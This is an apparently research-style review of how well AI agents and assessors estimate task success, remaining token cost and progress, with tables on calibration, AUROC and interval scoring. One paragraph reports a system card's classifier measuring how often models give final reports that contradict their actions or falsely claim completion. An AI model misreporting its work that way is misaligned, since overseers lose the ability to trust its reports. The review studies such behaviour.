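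An estimator that gave every task the model's overall success rate would have a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores that Kaddour and colleagues obtained before or after the run, with any prompt or combination of estimates, were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. An operator can't know the success rate exactly in advance, but could probably estimate it closely from earlier runs on similar tasks, and would then do better to use that rate than the assessor's estimates.

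### Why falling confidence carried little information

Estimates of success fall during the run, which appears to be an improvement for an overconfident model. From the first checkpoint to the last, ECE dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 for GPT and from 0.31 to 0.21 for Claude, but discrimination did not improve.

| Model | ECE at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.32, 0.32, 0.19 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
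| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65, 0.58, 0.54 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern they call "cold feet". It fell similarly in successful and failed runs, and the two groups' average confidence never differed by more than 0.05.

An estimator could produce such a decline just by lowering its estimates on a fixed schedule. Suppose it gives every run 0.6 at the first checkpoint, 0.4 at the second and 0.2 at the third. With a success rate of 0.27, its ECE falls from 0.33 to 0.13 and then to 0.07, because the estimates get closer to the success rate. Its AUROC is 0.5 at every checkpoint. Claude's mean estimates are nearly identical to these, and its ECE at the last two checkpoints is worse than the fixed schedule's. Some of this gap in ECE may be noise, since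 100 runs spread over several bins leave few in each. Claude's estimates varied from run to run, but the variation didn't match the outcomes.

Claude is also the only model whose drops in confidence were related to the outcome. Its confidence dropped more in runs that succeeded (0.46 on average) than in runs that failed (0.38), a weak correlation that just reaches significance ($r=-0.20$, $p=0.04$). An operator who stopped the runs with the steepest drops would therefore have stopped slightly more of the successful ones. GPT and Gemini showed no significant relation.

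Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so its later estimates may have contained some information about which runs would succeed. They were still far too high to use as probabilities, averaging 0.67 at the last checkpoint when the success rate was 0.22.

### Asking the assessor to find bugs

A reviewer who sets out to confirm that a patch works tends to notice what is right with it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore tried a second, bug-finding prompt for finished patches, which told the assessor to explore the context, look for flaws and report them before giving an estimate. In one case, an agent tried to make a library catalogue return an additional identifier by adding a single plausible line, but the patch failed. The standard assessor had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding assessor had given it 25%, after noticing that another function would still leave the identifier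 out of the response.

The bug-finding prompt gave the best average calibration of any single prompt for finished work. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The assessor took nearly twice as many steps, and the price per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most patches fail, a prompt can improve calibration by making the assessor more pessimistic either about all patches or specifically about the broken ones. To tell these effects apart, the researchers measured how far the estimates dropped on patches that passed and on patches that failed.

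| Model | Mean drop, passing patches | Mean drop, failing patches | p-value of the difference | AUROC, standard to bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered all estimates by about the same amount. Subtracting 0.12 from every estimate would have had nearly the same effect without reading any code. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the estimates, did much better than the prompt, cutting the ECE of GPT's standard estimates to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the curve on separate runs. If they used the same 100 runs, 0.01 understates the error, though the conclusion about the prompt would still hold. The prompt has the practical advantage of needing no labelled runs.

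For Gemini and Claude, the estimates dropped more on broken patches than on working ones, as expected if the assessor were finding real bugs. Neither difference is significant, so the evidence that discrimination improved is only suggestive.

The bug-finding prompt also reduced false agreement between models. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction before the run for 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Unanimous agreement among assessors is therefore weak evidence when they share an optimistic bias.

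### What 100 tasks can and cannot establish

Kaddour and colleagues report that the assessor distinguished successes from failures better before the run than after it, although it had less information. They suggest that a coherent-looking patch draws the assessor's attention to its surface and away from the difficulty of the task. In their example, an assessor gave a browser feature a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

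The AUROC values behind the claim come with wide 95% intervals.

| Model | Before the run | Finished patch, standard prompt | Finished patch, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

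The difference between the estimates before the run and the standard estimates afterwards isn't significant for any model. Kaddour and colleagues point out that it goes the same way in all three. That would happen by chance one time in eight even if the models' results were independent, and they aren't, because the models shared their tasks. Most of the intervals also include 0.5, so it isn't certain that the assessors could rank the tasks at all.

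The study gives no intervals for the checkpoints during the run. Because the same 100 tasks were used, they should be about as wide, roughly 0.13 in each direction. Gemini's 0.64 would then be barely distinguishable from chance, and Claude's fall from 0.62 to 0.52 could easily be noise. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, because a gap of 30 to 50 percentage points between the mean estimate and the success rate is too large for sampling error on 100 tasks to explain.

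### Rising in one study, falling in the other

Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from taking estimates at different points in the run. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the estimates fall only until the 75% mark. Once the patch is finished, Claude's mean rises from 0.17 to 0.61 and GPT's from 0.47 to 0.73. The assessor may be reacting to how complete the work looks, giving low estimates to a half-finished repair late in a run and higher ones to a finished repair, whether or not it works.

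Barkan and colleagues align runs by number of calls and carry each finished run's last estimate forward, so a growing share of the estimates at later steps comes from runs that have already ended in a submission. An agent about to submit presumably believes it has fixed the fault. The average could therefore climb as runs finished, even if confidence dipped in the middle of every run, because the dips would come at different call numbers and partly average out. This can't fully explain the rise for the Sonnet models, because Barkan and colleagues describe the models' confidence as growing on successful and failed tasks alike. Because the two studies align runs differently, step 50 in one and the 50% mark in the other are not the same stage of the work.

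The other differences in design are harder to weigh.

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | The agent itself, during the run | A separate assessor on the same model |
| Position in the run | Number of calls so far | Share of the agent's total steps |
| Access to the code | Can edit files and run tests | Can read files, cannot run tests |
| Instructions | Be well calibrated, the call budget is ample | Is the approach sound, are there signs of confusion? |
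| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |
| Claude models | Includes Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
| OpenAI models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2-Codex |

The instructions could well bias the estimates in opposite directions. A prompt that mentions signs of confusion encourages the assessor to look for them, and a long trajectory will nearly always contain a failed command or a change of plan. Telling an agent that it has more calls than it needs encourages higher estimates, at least early on. A live agent can also see its previous estimates and may stick to them, and it may rate its own plan more highly than an outside reader would. Because the studies share no model or benchmark, their results can't show which of these differences matters most.

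The study of web-search agents by Li and colleagues uses live questioning at points measured as a share of the run. Halfway through, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The ECE was 0.463, almost exactly the gap between those two numbers, which can happen only if confidence was too high at nearly every level. The agents were therefore overconfident even when they expressed doubt. Their final estimates were better calibrated but still well above the success rate. These results show that live agents can be very confident halfway through a run, although searching the web is a different task from repairing code.

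### Newer models

The models in the two coding studies were all released by the end of February 2026. In October, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Qwen-3.8 27B as estimators. Both read completed runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 and estimated the probability that the agent had succeeded. Because they judged other models' work, the results concern assessment after a run, not self-knowledge. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified; EnterpriseOps-Gym, which tests business workflows with many tools; and SkillsBench, which tests long tasks that require specialised skills. The researchers concentrated on the harder problems in each.

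| Estimator | Benchmark | Success rate | ECE | ECE if always certain of success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Verified | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SkillsBench | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | SWE-bench Verified | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
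| Qwen-3.8 27B | SkillsBench | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The fifth column gives the ECE of an estimator that assigns every run a 100% chance of success. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, GPT-5.6 Sol's ECE is within 0.03 of that value. ECE is low on SWE-bench Verified mostly because agents solve most of the tasks, which leaves less room for overconfidence. For the same reason, ECE could drop from one generation of agents to the next simply because the newer agents succeed more often.

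King and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the bug-finding prompt. A model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It collects evidence for and against each claim from the log, estimates the probability of each separately and multiplies the results. This lowered Qwen's ECE to between 0.09 and 0.13 on the three benchmarks. Multiplication alone lowers estimates (five claims at 0.95 each give 0.77), so part of the gain is probably a downward shift of the kind that Kaddour and colleagues saw in GPT-5.2-Codex. Qwen's AUROC is consistent with this, since it fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified and hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC rose on all three, including from 0.50 to 0.67 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, so for that model the smaller claims seem to have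 brought out information that a single overall judgement missed.

Qwen also assessed 304 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code software. When asked directly, it had an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.64. With the method of smaller claims, ECE improved to 0.11, but AUROC worsened to 0.54. The direct question was therefore better for picking out the runs most in need of review.

Outside software, *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models on household tasks in a simulated home. Before acting, an agent lists the task requirements it expects to meet and states the probability that its list is exactly right. It revises both during the run and looks back at the end. An agent can report high confidence while expecting to fail, for example when it is 90% sure that it will not get the key onto the table. The simulator sometimes makes an action fail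 or undoes finished work without an error message, so agents have to check what happened.

The forecasts moved closer to the real outcome as the run went on, though overconfidence remained widespread. This is a more hopeful result than the coding assessors' loss of confidence, but forecasting also gets easier as a run progresses. Late in a run, many of the requirements have already been met, and a forecast can largely restate what the agent already sees.

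AI companies publish related measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a check for final reports that contradict what the model did. An automated classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes in a set of environments shared with earlier models, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. In simulated audits, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. These checks measure honesty, and an honest agent can still be overconfident. If an agent runs the tests available to it, sees them pass and reports in good faith that it fixed the fault, the classifier would not flag the report, even if the hidden tests then fail.

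## Estimates of remaining cost

A log is a better check on an agent's estimate of how many more tokens it will use than on its estimate of success, because the log records the actual number of tokens but only a yes or no for success. The agent can give its token estimate as a single number or a range, before the run or at any point during it.

### Predicting token use before a run

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would need for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. Each model also attempted every task in four independent runs, which provided the actual token counts.

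The agent received the repository and its usual tools, with instructions to estimate how many tokens it would use to fix the fault, but not to fix it. It could read files and run existing tests. It then predicted its input and output tokens for each phase of work and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Each model made three predictions per task.

The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so a linear fit to those predictions explains about 15% of the variation in actual use. Input tokens were harder to predict for every model except Kimi K2, which reached 0.38. An agent rereads its whole history at each turn, so its input total depends on how many turns it takes and how much text each one adds.

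Correlation doesn't show whether the predictions are the right size. A model that always predicted a tenth of the true figure would have a perfect correlation. Bai and colleagues therefore also plotted predictions against actual use, and for every model, most predictions were too low. Predictions of input tokens stayed within a narrow range even on tasks that used millions.

No predictor could have avoided all of this error. When the same agent repeated the same task, its highest token count was on average about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as high. Experts' ratings of how long each repair would take a developer correlated only weakly with token use.

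The prompt included a worked example in which an agent predicts 1,268,500 tokens for an invented fault. To check whether this number had lowered the estimates, Bai and colleagues removed the example. Most models then stopped following the instructions, and only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still gave usable estimates. Both underestimated by more than before, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example didn't cause the underestimation. It probably helped by showing the models what size of number to expect, which means the main results may overstate how well the models can predict their own token use.

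Predicting a task's cost was more than twice as expensive as doing the task for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The prediction cost about a third as much as the task for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

### How a growing context raises the bill

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, predict costs at four points and compare a small trained predictor with the agents' own estimates.

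| Point | Quantity to predict | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Tokens for the whole run | The task |
| Start of a model call | Tokens for that call | The complete request |
| Within the call | Tokens for that call | The text generated so far |
| After the call | Tokens for the rest of the run | The results of the call |

TokenCast counts every token that the model provider processes, including the history it reprocesses on each call, while BAGEN counts only new tokens. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file with ten calls left, the file adds 5,000 tokens to BAGEN's count and 50,000 to TokenCast's.

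TokenCast divides a run into segments of one or more calls. Suppose segment $A$ has $n_A$ calls, starts with an input of $L_A$ tokens and costs $C_A$ in total. Its context grows by $g_A$ tokens. The remainder $b_A=C_A-n_AL_A$ is the cost beyond what the calls would have used just by rereading the starting input. When segment $B$ follows, the remainder of the two together is

$$b = b_A+b_B+n_B\,g_A$$

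The last term is there because each call in $B$ rereads everything that $A$ added.

In a run of three calls, for example, the first reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200. The second reads 1,500 after a tool returns 300, and writes 100. The third reads 2,000 after another tool returns 400, and writes 150. The first two calls use 2,800 tokens and add 1,000 to the context. Subtracting the starting input of 1,000 for each of them leaves a remainder of 800. The third call has a remainder of 150. The combined remainder is $800+150+1\times1{,}000=1{,}950$, and adding three times the starting input of 1,000 gives the correct total of 4,950.

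TokenCast learns to predict these quantities from past runs, using decision trees. One set of trees predicts the remaining cost directly. Another predicts the next segment and the rest of the run separately, and TokenCast uses the formula to combine the two predictions. Another model then corrects the combined forecast. The most useful inputs after a call include the size of the latest request, the number of open items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress. TokenCast makes no calls to a language model and takes about 33 milliseconds in total over a coding run.

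### Agents compared with a constant guess

Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models, and always tested TokenCast on tasks it had not been trained on. They compared it with a simple baseline, the history median, which predicts the median cost from the training tasks for the same benchmark, model and prediction point, and uses no other information about the run.

For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the mean absolute errors in tokens were:

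| Point | TokenCast | Agent's own estimate | History median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 144,000 | 152,000 | 179,000 |
| Start of a call | 64.5 | 70.9 | 74.2 |
| Within a call | 38.9 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| After a call | 80,000 | 126,000 | 130,000 |

The median GPT-5.4 run used 245,000 or 315,000 tokens, depending on the agent software, so an error of 152,000 tokens is about half of what a typical run uses.

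Before the run, GPT-5.4's error was 15% lower than the history median's. After a call, it was only 3% lower, even though the agent could now see what had happened and the median did not account for the number of calls already made. The other models show the same pattern on this benchmark. Across all six models, the agents' error was 12% to 22% lower than the median's before the run and 2% to 13% lower after a call.

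One reason may be that the agent inspects the repository before its first estimate, which gives it information the median lacks. The later evidence was also useful, since TokenCast cut the median's error by 38% after a call, and the agents may have used some of it too. Absolute error penalises estimates that are in the right order but too small, and a simple rescaling could improve them.

TokenCast's advantage appeared only once a run was under way. Across all benchmarks and models, its error before a run was on average 2.2% higher than that of the best alternative in each setting, but 30.4% lower within a call and 27.8% lower after one. Before coding runs, Claude Opus 4.6's own estimates had an error of 139,000 tokens, compared with 151,000 for TokenCast.

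TokenCast also needs logs of similar work. On kinds of task missing from its training data, its error after a call was 1.47 times that of the agent's own estimate. With twenty tasks of the new kind to learn from, the ratio fell to 0.85. An agent's own estimate is therefore most useful for kinds of task that have no past runs to learn from.

### Scoring a range of costs

Ouyang and colleagues asked the agents for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the cost. The 5th and 95th percentiles form an interval that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. On 48 tasks with many repeated runs, the agents' intervals contained the true cost 52.7% of the time before the run and 73% to 77% of the time at the later points. TokenCast's intervals contained it 82.0% of the time before the run and 90% to 93% of the time at the later points.

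Coverage alone is a poor score because an estimator can get 100% by giving an enormous interval. The standard interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery analyse in their work on proper scoring rules, charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval $[L,H]$, a true cost $R$ and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(H-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(L-R)\,\mathbf{1}[R<L]+\frac{2}{\alpha}(R-H)\,\mathbf{1}[R>H]$$

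Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each token by which the true value falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 tokens of width. An estimator gets its best expected score by reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of its predictive distribution.

Before the run, the agents' mean score was 3.33 million and TokenCast's was 1.55 million. The agents' intervals were 354,000 tokens wide on average, so misses account for the other 2.98 million. Dividing that by 20 and by the 47.3% of cases that missed puts the true token count about 315,000 tokens outside the interval in an average miss, which is nearly the average interval width.

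The comparison favours TokenCast because Ouyang and colleagues widened its intervals after checking them on separate tasks but left the agents' intervals unchanged. Anyone with past runs could widen an agent's intervals in the same way. The agents' percentiles are unreliable at face value, but they may still help identify which runs will be expensive.

### BAGEN's questions and scores

For each query, BAGEN's estimator outputs either an interval for the remaining cost, $R_k=C_T-C_k$, or the word "impossible". In Warehouse, it outputs three intervals, for the remaining weeks, storage and spending.

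Lin and colleagues first score the yes-or-no judgement and treat any interval as an answer of "feasible". For each of the two labels they calculate an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

For "impossible", precision is the share of "impossible" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of impossible cases that the estimator identifies. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels. Fail-F1 is the F1 score for "impossible" alone.

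They score the intervals only on runs that succeed. An answer of "impossible" gets zero, and an interval gets

$$S_k=\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat R_k^{\mathrm{lo}}\le R_k\le \hat R_k^{\mathrm{hi}}\bigr]\times\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\hat R_k^{\mathrm{hi}}-\hat R_k^{\mathrm{lo}}}{R_k}\right)$$

The first factor, coverage, is 1 if the interval contains the true remaining cost and 0 if it doesn't. The second, tightness, falls from 1 to 0 as the interval's width grows from zero to the remaining cost.

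In the search for Tolkien's college, both example answers contain the true cost.

| Query | True remaining cost | Answer | Width | BAGEN score | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 1 | 570 | 450 to 700 | 250 | $1-250/570=0.56$ | 250 |
| After turn 2 | 180 | 120 to 250 | 130 | $1-130/180=0.28$ | 130 |

The second interval is about half as wide as the first but gets half the score, because BAGEN measures width relative to the number of tokens remaining. The standard interval score measures width in tokens and rates the second interval as better. A relative measure makes it easier to compare a 1,000-token search with a coding run hundreds of times longer. But it becomes very strict near the end of a run, when ordinary uncertainty about the wording of one short final answer can take away most of the score.

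BAGEN's score can also penalise an estimator for giving its full range of uncertainty. Suppose the remaining cost is equally likely to be 200, 400 or 600 tokens. The expected scores are:

| Answer | Chance of containing the true cost | BAGEN score (higher is better) | 90% interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 600 | 100% | 0.11 | 400 |
| 400 to 600 | 67% | 0.39 | 1,533 |
| Exactly 400 | 33% | 0.33 | 2,667 |

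Only the first answer is sure to cover the true value, as the prompt requires, but BAGEN gives it the lowest score. The models in the main experiment didn't see the scoring formula, so they had no reason to adjust their answers to it. The formula could still rank a cautious model below a reckless one.

BAGEN also gives a score of zero to every interval that misses the true value. If 570 tokens remain, an interval of 450 to 560 is nearly right and one of 100 to 200 is badly wrong, but both score zero. The interval score for 90% intervals gives them penalties of 310 and 7,500. Because these penalties are measured in tokens, long runs dominate the average. Applying the score to the logarithm of the remaining tokens would measure relative error instead, and would keep the incentive to report honest percentiles.

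### How often the intervals were right

The hit rate is the share of cases from successful runs in which the interval contained the true remaining cost. Lin and colleagues report these rates:

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
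| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

A different model has the highest hit rate in each environment, and only one rate reaches 50%. Some rates are based on very few runs. Qwen3-235B solved 7% of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, so its 10.8% hit rate is based on nine runs.

These numbers can't show whether the models were overconfident, because the prompts don't specify a confidence level. Claude Opus 4.7's 46.4% in Sokoban would be good calibration for 50% intervals but very poor calibration for 90% intervals. The agents in the TokenCast study had a known target of 90% coverage, so a rate of 52.7% was clearly too low. Specifying a percentage in BAGEN's prompt would allow the same check.

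Lin and colleagues also list a "Reward" for each model, which the table above omits because it doesn't fit the printed formula. Under that formula, the average score can't exceed the hit rate, because tightness is never above 1. Yet in Sokoban, Gemini has a hit rate of 8.8% and a reward of 0.313. In Warehouse, the rewards exceed the hit rates for all five models, possibly because a hit requires all three intervals to be right while the reward averages over them. Sokoban has only one interval, so this can't explain the mismatch there.

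The formula Lin and colleagues use to train models doesn't explain the Warehouse rewards in their table either. It gives 0.2 for a correct "impossible" and up to 1.8 for a correct interval, so with a hit rate of 8.8% the average could not be above 0.2. In the later version of the paper, a graph shows Warehouse rewards of 0.10 to 0.40, but the table still lists 0.48 to 0.70. The runs published with the code might resolve the discrepancy.

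### Estimates that are too low

When an interval missed, the true value was usually above it. The first version of the paper by Lin and colleagues reports that underestimates outnumbered overestimates at every stage of the run in all 20 combinations of model and environment. The later version reports this for 17 of the 20. Gemini and Qwen underestimated the most, and the two Claude models came closest to an even split. Together with the findings of Bai and colleagues, this is fairly strong evidence that models underestimate how many tokens their work will take.

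The size of the bias is less certain. Most runs have moderate costs and a few have very high ones, so a model that predicts the most common cost will be too low more often than too high, even if it understands the task well.

Lin and colleagues also appear to include failed runs when they count these misses, although they exclude failed runs from the hit rate. Suppose a model predicts that it will solve a puzzle with another 500 tokens, but the agent gets stuck and uses 1,500 without solving it. This counts as an underestimate of cost, although the model's mistake was to predict success. Counting misses separately for successful and failed runs would show how much of the bias comes from wrongly predicting success.

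### Feasibility scores and constant answers

The feasibility scores are easiest to interpret in Warehouse. Half of its runs are feasible by construction and all runs have the same length, so half of the prefixes are feasible. An estimator that always answers "feasible" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for that class. Its F1 is $2\times0.5\times1/1.5=0.667$ for "feasible" and 0 for "impossible", which gives a macro-F1 of 33.3%.

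| Estimator in Warehouse | Macro-F1, first turn | Macro-F1, all turns | Fail-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.3% | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 64.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 35.0% | 63.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.0% | 60.8% | 56.0% |
| Always "feasible" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Always "impossible" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
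| Coin flip | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

After the first turn, all five models do worse than a coin flip. Both Claude models score exactly the same as an estimator that always gives one answer. Given the models' general optimism, the Claude models almost certainly answered "feasible" every time.

This result reflects the metric as well as the models. A constant answer and a coin flip are both right half the time and are equally uninformative, but macro-F1 gives the coin flip 50% and the constant answer 33.3%. After one turn of eleven, a model may have little evidence, and if it sensibly gives the same answer in every case, it will score lower than a model that guesses at random.

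Fail-F1 has the opposite problem, because always answering "impossible" gives 66.7% in Warehouse, higher than any of the five models scored. This advantage grows as failures become more common. About 93% of Qwen's Sokoban runs failed, and if the same share of prefixes came from failed runs, always answering "impossible" would give a Fail-F1 of 96%, compared with Qwen's 20.4%. In Search-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini and GPT-5.2 all had a Fail-F1 of zero, so they never correctly identified a run that would fail.

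The Warehouse scores improve from 33–42% to 61–67% when all turns count. Because the split is the same at every turn, the models must have judged feasibility better as the evidence accumulated.

In the other environments, the change is harder to interpret. Gemini's macro-F1 in Sokoban rose by 21.9 points between the first turn and all turns, while Qwen's on SWE-bench fell by 12.5. Long runs contribute more prefixes in these environments, so the share of prefixes from failed runs can also change, and this can shift the score even if the answers stay the same. For example, an estimator that always answers "feasible" would drop from 33.3% to 23.1% if the share of prefixes from successful runs fell from 50% to 30%.

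### Recognising failure late

On runs that eventually failed, the models still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of its budget. According to Lin and colleagues, this rate fell sharply only in the last 20% of the budget, too late to save much of it.

Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since BAGEN also applies the label "impossible" to prefixes that end before the decisive mistake. If every unfinished run had a 55% chance of success at the 60% point, and nothing in the log showed which runs would fail, an estimator that always gave the more likely answer would answer "feasible" every time, including for the runs that later failed.

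Whether 70% is too high therefore depends on how often the models answered "feasible" at the same point in successful runs. Their answers would help identify failing runs if that rate were 95%, but would be nearly useless if it were 72%. Asking for a probability would also help, because an estimator whose confidence falls from 95% to 55% still answers "feasible".

The warnings near the end may not require much understanding of the task, because the prompt shows both usage and budget. If a Sokoban agent has used 2,300 of its 2,500 tokens at about 250 per turn and the puzzle is still unsolved, simple arithmetic suggests that it will run out. Comparing the models' warnings with a rule based only on token use would show how much the models add.

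### Comparison with a straight line

For Warehouse, Lin and colleagues do compare the estimates with a simple calculation. It assumes that the agent will keep using resources at its average rate so far. If the agent has used $C_k$ after $k$ of $T$ turns, the remaining cost would be

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{lin}}=\frac{C_k}{k}\,T-C_k$$

If an agent has spent \$90,000 after three of eleven turns, its average is \$30,000 per turn. The forecast remaining cost is $30{,}000\times11-90{,}000$, or \$240,000.

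For storage, the midpoints of the models' intervals were closer to the actual values than this straight-line forecast in most comparisons, especially early in the run. Results for spending were mixed, and the straight-line forecast was often just as good.

The early advantage in storage is over a weak baseline. The company starts with empty shelves, and even the fastest order takes about two turns to arrive, so storage use after the first turn is close to zero. The straight line then projects almost no storage use for the rest of the run, and any estimator that accounts for the incoming goods will do better. Spending starts with the first orders, so its average rate is a more useful guide and the straight line is harder to beat.

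The calculation requires the length of the run, which is fixed in Warehouse but unknown in advance for a coding or search agent. The history median from the TokenCast study would be a suitable baseline for coding and search tasks because it uses only the costs of earlier runs. Lin and colleagues report no such baseline for their three environments with token budgets, so it is unclear whether the models' estimates there are better than a constant taken from past runs.

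## Estimates of progress

The log contains true values for success and cost but not for progress, so a researcher has to choose a definition of progress before scoring an estimate. The usual definitions can give very different values for the same step.

### Four definitions and one detour

Suppose a support agent has to refund a broken lamp and notify the customer, with a limit of eight actions. The customer has four orders that look alike. The shortest route takes five actions: open the customer's record, open the right order, read the refund rule, issue the refund and send the notice. The agent opens all three wrong orders before the right one, so it needs all eight.

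| Definition of progress | Formula | After step 1 | After step 4 | After step 7 | After step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps taken | $t/T$ | 13% | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Share of subgoals met | $m_t/M$ | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Shortest remaining distance | $1-d_t/d_0$ | 20% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of success | $V_t-V_0$ | +5 points | −20 points | +30 points | +40 points |

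Here $T$ is the length of the run, and $m_t$ is how many of the $M$ subgoals (the refund and the notice) are met. The distance $d_t$ is the fewest further actions that would finish the task. The prefix value $V_t$ is the agent's probability of success if it continues from step $t$, which researchers can estimate by running the agent many times from that point. The values behind the last row are invented. They start at 60% and fall to 40% after step 4, because the agent then needs all its remaining actions and a single mistake would make the run fail.

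The share of steps taken so far is easy to compute from any finished log, but it counts the wrong orders as progress, and it reaches 100% at the end of every run, even a failed one.

The share of subgoals completed depends on who writes the list. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, measures progress as the share of required end conditions that hold. *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for agents, gives each subtask a weight of 1 and each tool call 0.1, counts anything still running as half done, and extrapolates the remaining time from the total. In the lamp example, adding "right order found" as a third subgoal would raise progress after step 5 from 0% to 33%, though the agent did nothing different.

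Detours don't inflate the shortest distance, but it doesn't reflect progress made by ruling things out. After step 1, the agent can't tell the four orders apart and should expect to open 2.5 of them, so it needs 5.5 more actions on average. After step 4, only one order is left and the agent needs four more actions. An agent could therefore reasonably report some progress between these points, even though the shortest distance is four at both.

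A change in the chance of success includes both effects, but it depends on the agent as well as the task. A strong agent that starts with a 95% chance of success can gain at most 5 percentage points, however much work it does.

### Exact distances in DetourBench

Computing the shortest distance requires a complete map of the task. *DetourBench* makes this possible by building each task from a finite set of records, credentials and actions with fixed prerequisites. Once an agent has discovered a record, it can open it directly from anywhere, so going back costs nothing. An exhaustive search tries every state reachable in one action, then in two, and so on until it reaches success. This gives the minimum number of actions from the start, $L_o$. The same search from the state where a run stopped gives the remaining work $R_T$, and progress is

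$$P=1-\frac{R_T}{L_o}$$

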